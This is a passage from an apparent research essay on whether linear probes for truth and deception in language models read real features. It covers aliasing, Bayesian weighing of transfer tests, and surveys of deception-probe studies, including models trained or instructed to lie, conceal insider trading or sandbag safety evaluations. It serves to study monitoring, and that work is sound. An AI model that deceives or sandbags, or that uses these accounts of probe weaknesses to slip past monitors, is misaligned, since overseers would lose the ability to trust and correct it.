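P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀).

If the label is the prescribed answer, the positive examples are the trials with a true value of 0, and the AUROC is

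P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀).

The two scores add up to P(s₁ > s₀) + P(s₀ > s₁) + P(s₁ = s₀). These three cases cover every possibility, so the sum is 1. A probe that scores 0.1 as a detector of truth must therefore score 0.9 as a detector of the prescribed answer, whatever the model or layer.

Jayabahu trained the open-weight model Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning, rewarding true answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, over three training runs. The same probe detected almost perfectly the answer that training rewarded, with an AUROC of 0.994. A second probe, fitted on ally and rival trials together with the true value as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a linear probe could still read the true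 value. Calling the first probe a "truth probe" could therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it.

When two labels match throughout the training data (aliasing), that doesn't determine which one a probe will follow. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained on the same game, both learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the true value. Probes fitted on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. Even in Gemma, such probes ranked rival trials correctly at earlier layers and reversed the order only at later ones.

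Jayabahu cautions that some of the improvement from 0.006 to 1.000 may come from extra training data. The second probe had about 700 training examples and the first about 350, and Jayabahu didn't run a version with equal numbers. The second probe also needed labelled examples of the model answering falsely, which nobody would have for a model that had deceived people without getting caught.

The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the input rather than anything like a belief. To test this, Jayabahu wrote a version where the model must work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a copy of Gemma-2-9B prompted to deceive rivals, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16, then rose to 1.000. The stated value, by comparison, was readable by layer 4. That delay is evidence against simple copying. But none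 of the models deceived rivals reliably in this version, so the main result still depends on a stated value.

The model may not use the information that the second probe reads. When Jayabahu pushed the trained Gemma model's activations along that probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In the copy that followed a prompt, the direction fitted on ally trials changed answers more, although it was much worse at detecting truth. These tests applied the same push on every trial, so they can't show whether the push changed how the model uses the truth or generally biased it towards one answer.

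### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often refit the probe for each prompt or model version they compare. The score may then fall because the activations changed or because the refitted probe uses a direction that tracks a different label.

Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen system prompts that differed in how they told it to treat rivals, without changing the model's weights. One prompt served as the reference. For each of the other fourteen, a probe was refitted on that prompt's ally trials and tested on rival trials. The AUROCs for truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of truth. A probe fitted under the reference prompt and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all fourteen.

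The largest gap came from a prompt on which both probes had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. A researcher with only ally trials would have had no reason to prefer either probe.

Freezing a probe isn't always better than refitting it. In the trained Gemma model, directions that Jayabahu fitted on the stated-value game had AUROCs as low as 0.282 on the queue game, while probes refitted on the queue game reached 1.000. Freezing a probe tests only whether the old direction still works, so refitting is needed to test whether any direction does. Jayabahu recommends reporting both results before concluding that a model's representation has changed.

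### Properties that never vary in training

Grue, the swapped cats and dogs, and the prescribed answer all have the same mathematical form. Let a be +1 or −1 depending on the concept, and b be +1 or −1 depending on some other property. The product a·b is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. Apart from the choice of sign, this is the *exclusive-or* function.

In Jayabahu's game, a is the true value, b is +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival, and a·b is the prescribed answer. For emeralds, a is +1 for green and −1 for blue, b is +1 before 2030 and −1 afterwards, and a·b is +1 for grue and −1 for bleen. Multiplying a·b by b gives a, because b·b is always 1. So green is as easy to define from grue as grue is from green, as Goodman pointed out.

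Now suppose that a network encodes a and a·b along separate directions, and that b is +1 in every training example. If a linear probe puts weight w₁ on the first and w₂ on the second, its score is

s = w₁a + w₂ab.

In training, a·b equals a, so the score is (w₁ + w₂)a. Any weights with a positive sum classify every training example correctly. When b is −1, the score becomes (w₁ − w₂)a.

| w₁ | w₂ | Score in training (b = +1) | Score on new data (b = −1) |
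|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3a | a |
| 1 | 1 | 2a | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3a | −a |

All three probes classify the training data perfectly. On the new data, the first still works, the second gives every example the same score, and the third gets every example wrong. Jayabahu's probe with an AUROC of 0.006 behaved like the third, although Jayabahu notes that matching labels don't prove that a network has two separate directions.

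An ordinary surface cue is a problem because it correlates with the label. But b never changes in training, so it can't correlate with anything, and a researcher checking the dataset for correlated properties would miss it. For example, if the network encodes the product of truth and "is about geography", a truth probe trained only on geography might fail on history.

Networks do seem to encode some products. Jayabahu describes earlier work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who found that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes two other directions. One represents truth in general. The other reverses when a statement contains a negation, so it behaves like the product of truth and negation. Such a mixture could explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than chance. Some products have no obvious use. For example, a linear probe can tell from the activations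 of Llama-2-13B whether a statement either begins with "Alice:" or contains "not", but not both.

Truth probes often work on new topics, probably because networks encode most such products more weakly than the basic properties. If every product were encoded as strongly, probes would almost never transfer, because nearly every new dataset changes something that was constant in the old one. Suppose a has strength 2 in the activations, a·b has strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. A difference-of-means probe weights each direction by its strength, so its score is proportional to 2²a + 1²ab. That is 5a in training, where b is 1, and 3a when b is −1. The probe still classifies correctly, but the gap between the classes is smaller, so noise causes more mistakes.

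### What more data can rule out

Several labels can agree on the training data, and a probe's name is a hypothesis about which of them it will follow on new data. The probe's score on the training distribution, however high, can't show which one it will follow. Some of the labels may still be more plausible than others, and other data could narrow the choice.

Suppose ten properties are constant in the training data. Multiplying the concept by any selection of them gives a label that matches the concept on every training example. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 selections, including the empty one, which gives the concept itself, so 1,023 other labels fit the data equally well. Ten kinds of new example can rule out all 1,023, if each kind changes one property and leaves the other nine alone. This works because each of those labels involves at least one of the ten properties, and is wrong when only that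 property changes.

The ten tests are less conclusive for a real probe, which may follow a mixture of labels. Such a probe can pass all ten and still fail when two properties change at once. This is one reason to train probes on many domains together. Researchers also have to think of a property before they can design a test that varies it.

However, researchers with access to a network's activations have an advantage over Goodman's observers of emeralds. A linear probe can track a rival concept only if a weighted sum of the activations can pick it out. The activations may contain nothing that corresponds to "true until 2030 and false from then on", and researchers can check this by training a probe on examples labelled that way.

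The hardest alternative to rule out is that a probe measures the labeller's opinion rather than truth. New examples don't help, because someone has to label them too. But labellers make mistakes, and people sometimes discover them years later. If a probe had already classified the mislabelled statements correctly, that would be some evidence that it measures truth.

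## Why would success on new data be evidence for a real feature?

Many realists think a probe's success on unfamiliar data would be a strange coincidence unless the probe read a variable for the concept. Philosophers have debated for fifty years whether the same reasoning justifies believing in electrons and other things nobody can see.

### The no-miracles argument

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, scientific realists hold that our best theories give us knowledge of the world, including the parts we can't observe. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam called realism "the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle". If electrons didn't exist, it would be astonishing that theories about them predict so many measurements correctly. Philosophers call this the *no-miracles argument*.

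Musgrave's *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* treats that argument as an inference to the best explanation. He borrows an example from van Fraassen, in which someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, finds that cheese has disappeared, and infers that there is a mouse. Musgrave thinks such inferences show only that it is reasonable to believe the best available explanation tentatively, since it may still turn out to be false.

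He also argues that an instrumentalist can't use the same inference to reach a weaker conclusion. Rain explains why the streets are wet, but "everything looks as if it had rained" doesn't. Similarly, "the network behaves as if it had a variable for deception" doesn't explain why a deception probe works. An instrumentalist can accept this and leave the probe's success unexplained.

Realists usually give extra weight to novel predictions. Einstein's general relativity predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, and Arthur Eddington's expedition later confirmed it. If Einstein had adjusted the theory to fit the measurement, the agreement would have been much less impressive. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) describes two definitions of novelty. Imre Lakatos required that nobody knew the evidence when the theory was constructed, while Elie Zahar required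 only that nobody used it to construct the theory. Zahar's definition suits probes better because an old dataset can still provide a novel test if nobody used it to fit the probe, choose its layer or set its threshold.

### The argument applied to a probe

For a probe, the argument goes as follows:

1. The probe succeeds, without refitting, on data unlike its training data.
2. If the network has a variable for the concept and the probe reads it, this success was to be expected.
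3. If the probe reads anything else, this success was unlikely.
4. Therefore, the probe probably reads a variable for the concept.

Researchers already reason this way. *H-Probes* (2026) describes probes that read the structure of a tree, such as the distance between two of its nodes, from a language model's activations. A distance probe trained on trees of depth one or two also worked on trees of depth three or four. The paper takes this to suggest that the probe tracks "genuine hierarchical structure" and hasn't just memorised shallow statistics. Success on deeper trees counts against memorisation, but the third premise covers every other explanation too, such as that the probe measures how far apart two nodes appear in the text.

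Something must explain a probe's success, but it need not be the feature the probe is named after. Musgrave gives a similar example from astronomy, which he takes from the philosopher Jack Smart. Ptolemy's system wrongly put the Earth at the centre, but it predicted the apparent motions of the planets well because its predictions were close to those of Copernicus's system. A person could therefore be a realist about Copernicus's system and an instrumentalist about Ptolemy's. Likewise, a deception probe might succeed because it tracks a real variable for role-play, if the model is role-playing whenever it lies in the test data.

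Frost-Arnold, in *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism*, objects that scientific realism makes no new predictions and doesn't unify separate findings, so scientists wouldn't normally accept it as an explanation. This objection is weaker against a claim about a particular probe. If a network has a variable for deception, changing its value should change whether the model deceives, which researchers can test.

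### Claims about the world and claims about the network

In 2024, the philosophers Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel applied the no-miracles argument to AI systems used in science, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. AlphaFold 2 would probably succeed if it represented proteins accurately and probably fail if it didn't, so its success suggests that it does. Rowbottom and colleagues claim only that this argument is as good as Putnam's original, not that it is sound. They point out that a critic who rejects its conclusion about AI could therefore use it against Putnam.

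Philosophers disagree about whether anything inside an AI system can be *about* proteins, as a representation of proteins would have to be. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026), in *Explaining AI's successes*, avoid this dispute by arguing only for *quasi-representations*, which would count as representations if they were about something. They illustrate the idea with GraphCast, a weather-forecasting system. They consider this argument more plausible because it claims less, and say it suits both anti-realists and selective realists, who believe only some parts of successful theories.

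Quasi-representations would be enough for many uses of probes. If something in a network reliably corresponds to lying, a safety team can monitor it even if it doesn't represent lying. But the team still needs to know what it corresponds to, because a variable for role-play could match lying in every test and then miss a lie told outside role-play.

These arguments are about how a network represents the world, but a probe's builder makes a claim about the network itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the no-miracles argument for both kinds of claim. They first argue that networks predict new data so well that it would be miraculous if their internal states corresponded to nothing in the world. They then argue that a researcher's explanation of a network is probably close to how the network works if it predicts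 the relevant information in the activations at every layer, and if interventions show that those activations meet Harding's criteria for representation.

A transfer test provides much less evidence than Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for. A probe usually predicts one label from one layer, and its success doesn't show that the network uses the information. The network's own success doesn't show this either, since a language model may answer geography questions well while a truth probe detects only probable wording.

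### How much should a successful test change someone's mind?

Let H be the hypothesis that the probe reads a variable for the concept, and S the event that it passes a transfer test. By Bayes' theorem,

P(H | S) = P(S | H) P(H) / [P(S | H) P(H) + P(S | ¬H) (1 − P(H))].

Suppose someone gives H a probability of 0.3 before the test and thinks the probe has a 90% chance of passing if H is true. Suppose also that if H is false, the probe reads a surface cue. How much the result should change the probability of H then depends on how likely the probe is to pass by reading that cue.

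| Chance that a surface cue passes | Belief in H after a pass | Belief in H after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.04 |

Success on new data supports the claim that a probe tracks a real feature only if the probe would probably have failed under rival explanations. If a probe that relied on a surface cue would usually pass the same test, passing it gives little reason to believe the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a related point about realism in general, arguing that it requires evidence that singles out one hypothesis.

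Many easy tests are a poor substitute for one hard test. A pass multiplies the odds of H by P(S | H) / P(S | ¬H), which is 1.125 in the first row and 9 in the third. Ten independent passes of the easy test multiply the odds by only about 3.2. The tests also may not be independent. If ten topics have the same prompt template, a probe that detects the template will pass all ten, so the last nine passes add almost no evidence.

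Jayabahu ran a test that any probe relying on a particular surface cue would fail. In the queue game, the model works out a secret value by comparing two queues. Jayabahu fitted a probe on prompts with only one version of the rule, so the value always matched which queue was longer. When Jayabahu reversed the rule without refitting the probe, its AUROC was 0.000 at two layers, because it had learned which queue was longer.

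A probe could read many things other than the concept, and P(S | ¬H) is an average over all of them. Suppose that if H is false, there is a 70% chance that the probe reads a cue that gives it a 10% chance of passing, and a 30% chance that it reads one that gives it a 95% chance. P(S | ¬H) is then 35.5%, so a pass raises belief in H only to 0.52. About 80% of the remaining doubt comes from the second cue, which the test was unlikely to expose.

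### A perfect score with a shared template

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained linear probes to detect lies in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The experiment used twelve facts each from geography, science and history. For each fact, the model gave an honest answer to a direct question and a lie as part of a fiction game. Nyoma trained each probe on one subject and tested it on the other two. All six transfer scores were 1.000.

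Nyoma warns that the probe may have learned to recognise the fiction-game template, which appeared in every lie prompt and no honest prompt. A template detector would be almost certain to pass these tests. If it were certain to pass, and a probe that tracked a deception variable had a 90% chance of passing, the perfect scores would lower someone's probability that the probe tracks the variable from 0.30 to 0.28.

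The results by layer also fit the template explanation. When Nyoma trained probes on geography and tested them on science, the AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer. A network should need several layers to compute whether an answer is deceptive, but a probe could detect a difference in the prompt's wording almost from the first layer.

Nyoma then ran a harder test with a second kind of lie, told in a bluffing game where the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one game were tested on the other. To compare models with activations of different sizes, Nyoma replaced each activation with its cosine similarities to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. The mean AUROC was 0.873 when training and testing used the same model family, and 0.821 when the model family changed as well as the game.

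The fiction-game template alone can't explain these scores. But both games instruct the model to mislead someone, so a probe that detects this instruction could still score well. A better test would use models that lie without being told to, as Cooney and colleagues did with a different probe.

The probe could also have relied on prompt length, since the lie prompts were longer. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2, a model with a different architecture, stayed at 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer from Qwen to Phi-3, a third model, fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. The padding had an unusually strong effect on Phi-3's activations, so Nyoma couldn't tell whether the probe had relied on length or the padding itself had caused the failure.

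Probes trained on English lies also scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even when the prompts were equal in length. Nyoma considers this the strongest transfer result. The result rules out English wording and prompt length as explanations, but a probe that detects an instruction to lie might also work in all five languages.

### The base-rate objection

Critics of the no-miracles argument say it commits the *base-rate fallacy*, which means ignoring how probable something was before the evidence came in. A doctor commits it by trusting a positive test for a very rare disease without considering that most positive results may be false alarms. Similarly, a theory may be much more likely to succeed if it is true than if it is false, but it can still be improbable after succeeding if few theories of its kind are true.

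Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, calculates when success makes a hypothesis more likely than not. Let h be its prior probability and s′ the chance that it would succeed if it were false. If a true hypothesis always succeeds, the condition is

s′ < h / (1 − h).

Sprenger suggests that s′ might be about a quarter, because false theories such as Newtonian mechanics often predict well. The prior must then be above one fifth. (The paper gives one third, but that doesn't follow from its formula.) If the prior is 0.05, s′ must be below about 0.05. Assuming such a low value is close to assuming that only truth can explain success, which a critic of realism wouldn't grant.

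A sceptic might well set a prior of 0.05 that a network has a deception variable, since networks may deceive without one. Passing the test in the table's third row would raise this to 0.32. Passing two such tests would raise it to 0.81, provided that passing one didn't make a rival more likely to pass the other. With a low prior, we therefore need several demanding tests that break different cues.

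The objection also applies to instrumentalists who want to use a probe on new text, because Sprenger's hypothesis is only that a theory is empirically adequate, not true. Passing a few tests justifies believing that a probe will work on untested text only if the prior probability that it will is high enough.

Sprenger thinks that a theory's stability can help the realist. Suppose a theory has j satisfactory rivals, including ones nobody has thought of. Sprenger gives the theory a 1/(j + 1) chance of being the adequate one, and assigns the same probability to a long period without major theoretical change. If one rival and nine rivals are equally likely, the theory's prior is (1/2 + 1/10)/2 = 0.3. With s′ at a quarter, success raises this to 0.63. A long period of stability makes it more likely that there is only one rival, which raises the figure to 0.75. The equivalent for probes would be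 a long and determined search for surface cues that found none. Research on deception probes is too recent to offer much evidence of this kind.

Another reply, from Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, estimates the base rate from how often theories in a field succeed. If f is the share that succeed and s is the chance that a true theory succeeds, the share of true theories is

(f − s′) / (s − s′).

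Suppose 30% of theories succeed (f = 0.3), with true theories succeeding 90% of the time (s = 0.9) and false ones 10% of the time (s′ = 0.1). Then a quarter of the theories are true, and a theory that succeeds has a 0.75 chance of being true. For probes, the estimated share that read the concept becomes very sensitive to the success rate when probes that read surface cues usually pass too. If s′ is 0.8 and s is still 0.9, a success rate of 81% means that a tenth of the probes read the concept, while 85% means that half of them do.

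In *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, Boge (2018) doubts that a field's success rate can justify believing its next theory. In nuclear physics, several models make successful predictions but rest on assumptions that contradict one another, so they can't all be true.

### Selective reporting

Estimating a success rate also requires counting failures, and researchers may not publish theirs. Even within a single project, a researcher can try many layers, training sets and kinds of probe, then report the combination that transfers best.

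Suppose a surface cue has a 10% chance of passing a test at any one layer, and a researcher tries twenty layers. If the results were independent, the cue would have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of passing at least once. A real variable would almost always pass at some layer. With a prior of 0.3 that the variable is real, a pass at the best layer would then raise that probability to only 0.33, while a pass on a single planned test would raise it to 0.79. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so trying many layers weakens the evidence less than this calculation implies, but how much less is hard to estimate.

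Researchers can avoid most of this problem by choosing the layer and threshold on other data, or by reporting every result. Nyoma reported all six transfers between subjects. Jayabahu wrote down a prediction about how probes would transfer between five wordings of a prompt, then tested all twenty ordered pairs. These practices don't remove a cue that every test shares, such as Nyoma's fiction-game template.

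Researchers also have to decide in advance what counts as success. When Nyoma added the deception direction to the activations for honest answers, the correct word disappeared from all eight answers, but the answers were incoherent. When Nyoma required a plausible false answer, none of the eight succeeded, and subtracting the direction from deceptive activations never restored the truth. This counts against a strong realist reading of that probe, though a push large enough to make the text incoherent may have damaged other information as well.

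### Does selection explain success?

Van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* that the success of current theories isn't surprising, because scientists discard theories that fail. Similarly, if people keep only the probes that pass their tests, we should expect the probes in use to have good records.

Realists reply that selection explains why we have successful theories but not why any particular one succeeds. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin compared this to Wimbledon, where the qualifying rounds explain why only great players reach the final but not what makes each finalist great. With probes, we can also test whether selection is the whole explanation by trying the probe on another dataset. A probe that passed by luck will probably fail there, while one that reads a stable property should keep working wherever that property still correlates with the label.

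Pizzochero and Ratti raise the related problem that fitting a classifier is itself a kind of selection, because it picks weights that suit the patterns in the training data. If the new data contain the same patterns, the fitting process explains why the classifier works on them too, so its success is not surprising.

Pizzochero and Ratti trained an image classifier to detect breast cancer in lymph-node tissue from one Dutch hospital. Its AUROC was 0.98 on new slides from that hospital and 0.94 on slides from another hospital, which had prepared and stained them differently. They then used the classifier's activations to measure how far each image from the second hospital was from its ten nearest training images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median distance was 0.11 for images the classifier got right and 0.19 for those it got wrong. They conclude that the classifier works mainly where new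 images resemble old ones.

On their view, this leaves the realist with a dilemma. If a prediction is novel only when the new data share no patterns with the training data, classifiers almost never make successful novel predictions. If a prediction on any shifted data counts as novel, fitting explains most of the success, and the no-miracles argument loses its force.

The distances are weaker evidence than they seem. Pizzochero and Ratti measured them in the activations that the classifier's final layer uses to give its answer. In those activations, an image that the classifier confidently gets right tends to be near training images of its class, even if it looks quite different from them.

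The dilemma also matters less for probes than for Putnam's argument. A realist about a probe only needs its success to be much less likely, not miraculous, if the probe tracked something other than the concept. Pizzochero and Ratti think the slides from the second hospital provide this kind of evidence, because a classifier that relied on the first hospital's staining would probably have failed on them. The classifier's success suggests that it uses patterns common to both hospitals' slides, which they take to be signs of cancer. Nyoma's two games both involve deception, but both also include an instruction to mislead, so the probe could be tracking the instruction instead.

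## How well do honesty and deception probes hold up on new data?

The best-known result in favour of deception probes comes from testing them on data very different from their training data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained one probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another on simple role-play scenarios. They then tested whether the probes could detect more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations.

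*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the instruction-based training. A system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the researchers insert the same true statement as the model's reply in both cases, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. They leave out the activations of the last five tokens, so the probe is trained on the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the words that settle whether the statement is true. Because the remaining words are identical in both cases, the probe can only learn how the instruction changed the activations. Natarajan and colleagues think it learns the intent to deceive.

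Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on their test sets. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The threshold error that Cooney and colleagues later found affects these recall figures but not the AUROCs. The 1% rate applies only to chat unrelated to deception, so it is weak evidence of how often the probe flags an honest answer from a model that had a reason to lie.

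Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probes promising but not good enough to be a robust defence. Natarajan and colleagues reported that the probe made errors when combining the scores of individual tokens and sometimes flagged completely honest responses. In follow-up work, Parrack and others found that such probes also often flag harmless fiction and role-play.

### The same method on smaller models

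*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) applied the instruction-based method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 306 true facts. Three of the five probes had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out facts. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on AI Liar, a set of 54 examples in which the model has some goal. But on 742 role-play examples, the best probe scored 0.706, compared with 0.964 for the original probe on the 70B model.

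The way the two test sets were built may explain the gap between them. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive examples have the same question and answer, and only the background in the system prompt makes the answer deceptive. The training data have the same structure. In the role-play set, the scenario and question are the same and only the answer differs. A probe that detects a deceptive set-up, rather than lies, can therefore do very well on AI Liar but would do no better than chance on the role-play set.

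An informal replication in 2026 used five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It trained a probe on each of three test sets from the original work (role-play, insider trading and deliberate underperformance), rather than on instructed facts, and tested it on the other two. The average AUROC was about 0.9 within a dataset and 0.468 across datasets. Probes trained on role-play did worst on deliberate underperformance, scoring between 0.157 and 0.273, far below chance. The role-play set contains free-form dialogue and the underperformance set contains multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned something about format. The 70B model also wrote the answers, so the small models may not have represented them as lies of their own.

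Larger models may be easier to probe. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. On prompted lies, all four tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Poor results on small models are therefore weak evidence about large ones. But they mention earlier work in which probes of the Goldowsky-Dill design performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic.

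### One probe for all lies, or one for each kind

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, tests detectors on many kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, in seven datasets, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026). Kretschmar and colleagues evaluated three probes, and only the one trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies in a dataset built from questions about hazardous knowledge.

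*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors tested on Liars' Bench fail most often when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. This is a serious weakness, because a second language model could catch the other lies by reading the transcript, without a probe. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks on Liars' Bench data and varied how many of the model's layers the networks could read. Access to more layers did not always improve results on types of lie missing from the training data.

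Natarajan and colleagues asked whether a better training prompt could produce a probe that works on every kind of deception. They used Gemma-2-9B-IT and wrote 57 pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. Some pairs targeted a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies, while others only changed the wording. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of the model's own responses.

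The original prompts gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The single probe that did best on a small validation set raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best targeted probe separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The 0.797 is optimistic because it comes from picking each winner after seeing the test results. Natarajan and colleagues checked for this by picking the best of 16 probes on half of each dataset and testing it on the other half. The same probe came first on both halves 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the advantage of matching the probe to the dataset is at least partly real.

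They also generated new test sets for 16 kinds of deception, so they knew in advance which probe should work best on each. The matched probe beat the original one in 12 cases and ranked among the top three in 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. But several test sets were easy for many probes, which suggests the probes also have something in common.

Even the best matched probes did much worse than probes trained directly on the test datasets, which scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Those directly trained probes could be relying on surface cues, so their high scores don't prove that the model represents each kind of deception clearly.

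### Honest answers that break the rules

The original prompts did worst on a set of questions about known facts, with an AUROC of 0.374. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes, and the model answers truthfully. The original probe flagged this answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to tell an overt lie did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may flag truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

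von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this kind of explanation more directly. They collected 8,916 responses from three open-weight models to questions such as whether the Earth is a globe. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the earlier probes they tested on Llama-3.3-70B separated the true and false answers well.

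However, whether an answer was true could be predicted from the system prompt alone, because only the characters gave false answers. So von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same character's system prompt. They also wrote arithmetic questions in which the right answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model replies either "(13)" or "[11]".

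The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers as more honest than false ones. The last row shows a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed.

| Training data | Different system prompts | Same character prompt | Truth breaks the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed facts (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
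| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, including forced wrong answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The DolusChat probe had by far the largest training set, almost 130,000 responses, and adding the shared character prompt hardly affected it. Yet it nearly always scored a wrong answer in the correct brackets as more honest than a correct answer in the wrong brackets. In its training data, honest answers repeat what the system prompt says and lies contradict it, so more examples of the same kind would not separate honesty from agreement with the prompt.

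The instructed-facts probe may have a similar problem. A model told to deceive disobeys when it states a true fact, so the examples labelled "deceptive" are also examples of disobedience. Leaving out the end of each fact should weaken this cue but may not remove it. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest a more general cause: developers train models to be honest, so a model may represent lying as a kind of rule-breaking.

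### Repairing a probe with different training data

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on true and false statements about cities, Spanish translations and chemical symbols, including negated ones. They also used yes-or-no questions with an instruction always to give the wrong answer. On these questions, the false answer obeys the instruction and is also far more probable. A probe trained on both sets can't use obedience or probability as a substitute for truth.

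The perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, because the training data had already separated truth from obedience. The result with the characters is more impressive, because the training data included no characters. The probe's AUROC on the characters' answers was at least 0.900 across three models. But the true answers were again the disobedient ones, so the test checks for the same cue that the training data were designed to remove.

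There are probably other cues that nobody has found. Von Klinski and colleagues designed three tests, including the formatting test, to expose particular cues. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three almost perfectly, but it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

Changes in writing style can also break a probe. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style changed. When Kumar trained probes on several styles, their average AUROC on unseen styles was between 0.979 and 0.983. Kumar concludes that the original training data was too narrow and that linear probes can cope with new styles. Training on several styles doesn't solve the problem of new kinds of deception. The probes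 also failed to transfer between domains, and Kumar found that reading the wrong layer was not the cause.

More varied training data did not help in Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie, which changes the models' internal computation, unlike training a probe on frozen activations. The training examples came from 12 settings designed to make models lie, including flattery, denial of abilities and false explanations of how they had reached an answer. On the kinds of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

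This result suggests that probes don't transfer badly mainly because they are linear, since a far more flexible method also transferred badly. It can't show whether models have a linear direction for deception, because the detectors weren't limited to linear directions. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lie did. Detectors trained on a model's denials that it could draw with text characters worked well on a model pretending to be bad at chess, which also involves claiming to be unable to do something. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

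Kumar's training data varied the style while the deception stayed the same, and von Klinski and colleagues added examples that made a particular cue misleading. Hopkins and colleagues instead combined several kinds of lie, each of which may have had its own cue. A detector can do well on such a collection by learning all the cues, but then fail on a new kind of lie that lacks them.

### False alarms after transfer

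A probe can still catch lies on new data but flag so many honest responses that it becomes too expensive to use. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used probes to decide which of a model's responses an expensive, trusted reviewer should check during training. They set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the lies in the DolusChat dataset, then measured how many honest responses it flagged.

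A probe trained on DolusChat itself flagged 0.3% of honest responses in a 70B Llama model, while probes trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%. In a 32B Qwen model, the rate was 1.9% for the DolusChat probe and between 43% and 67% for the others. If one response in a hundred were a lie, about three-quarters of the flagged responses would be lies at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, but only about 6% would be at 14%. Hollinsworth and colleagues also needed labelled lies from DolusChat to set the threshold, and someone facing an unfamiliar kind of deception wouldn't have any.

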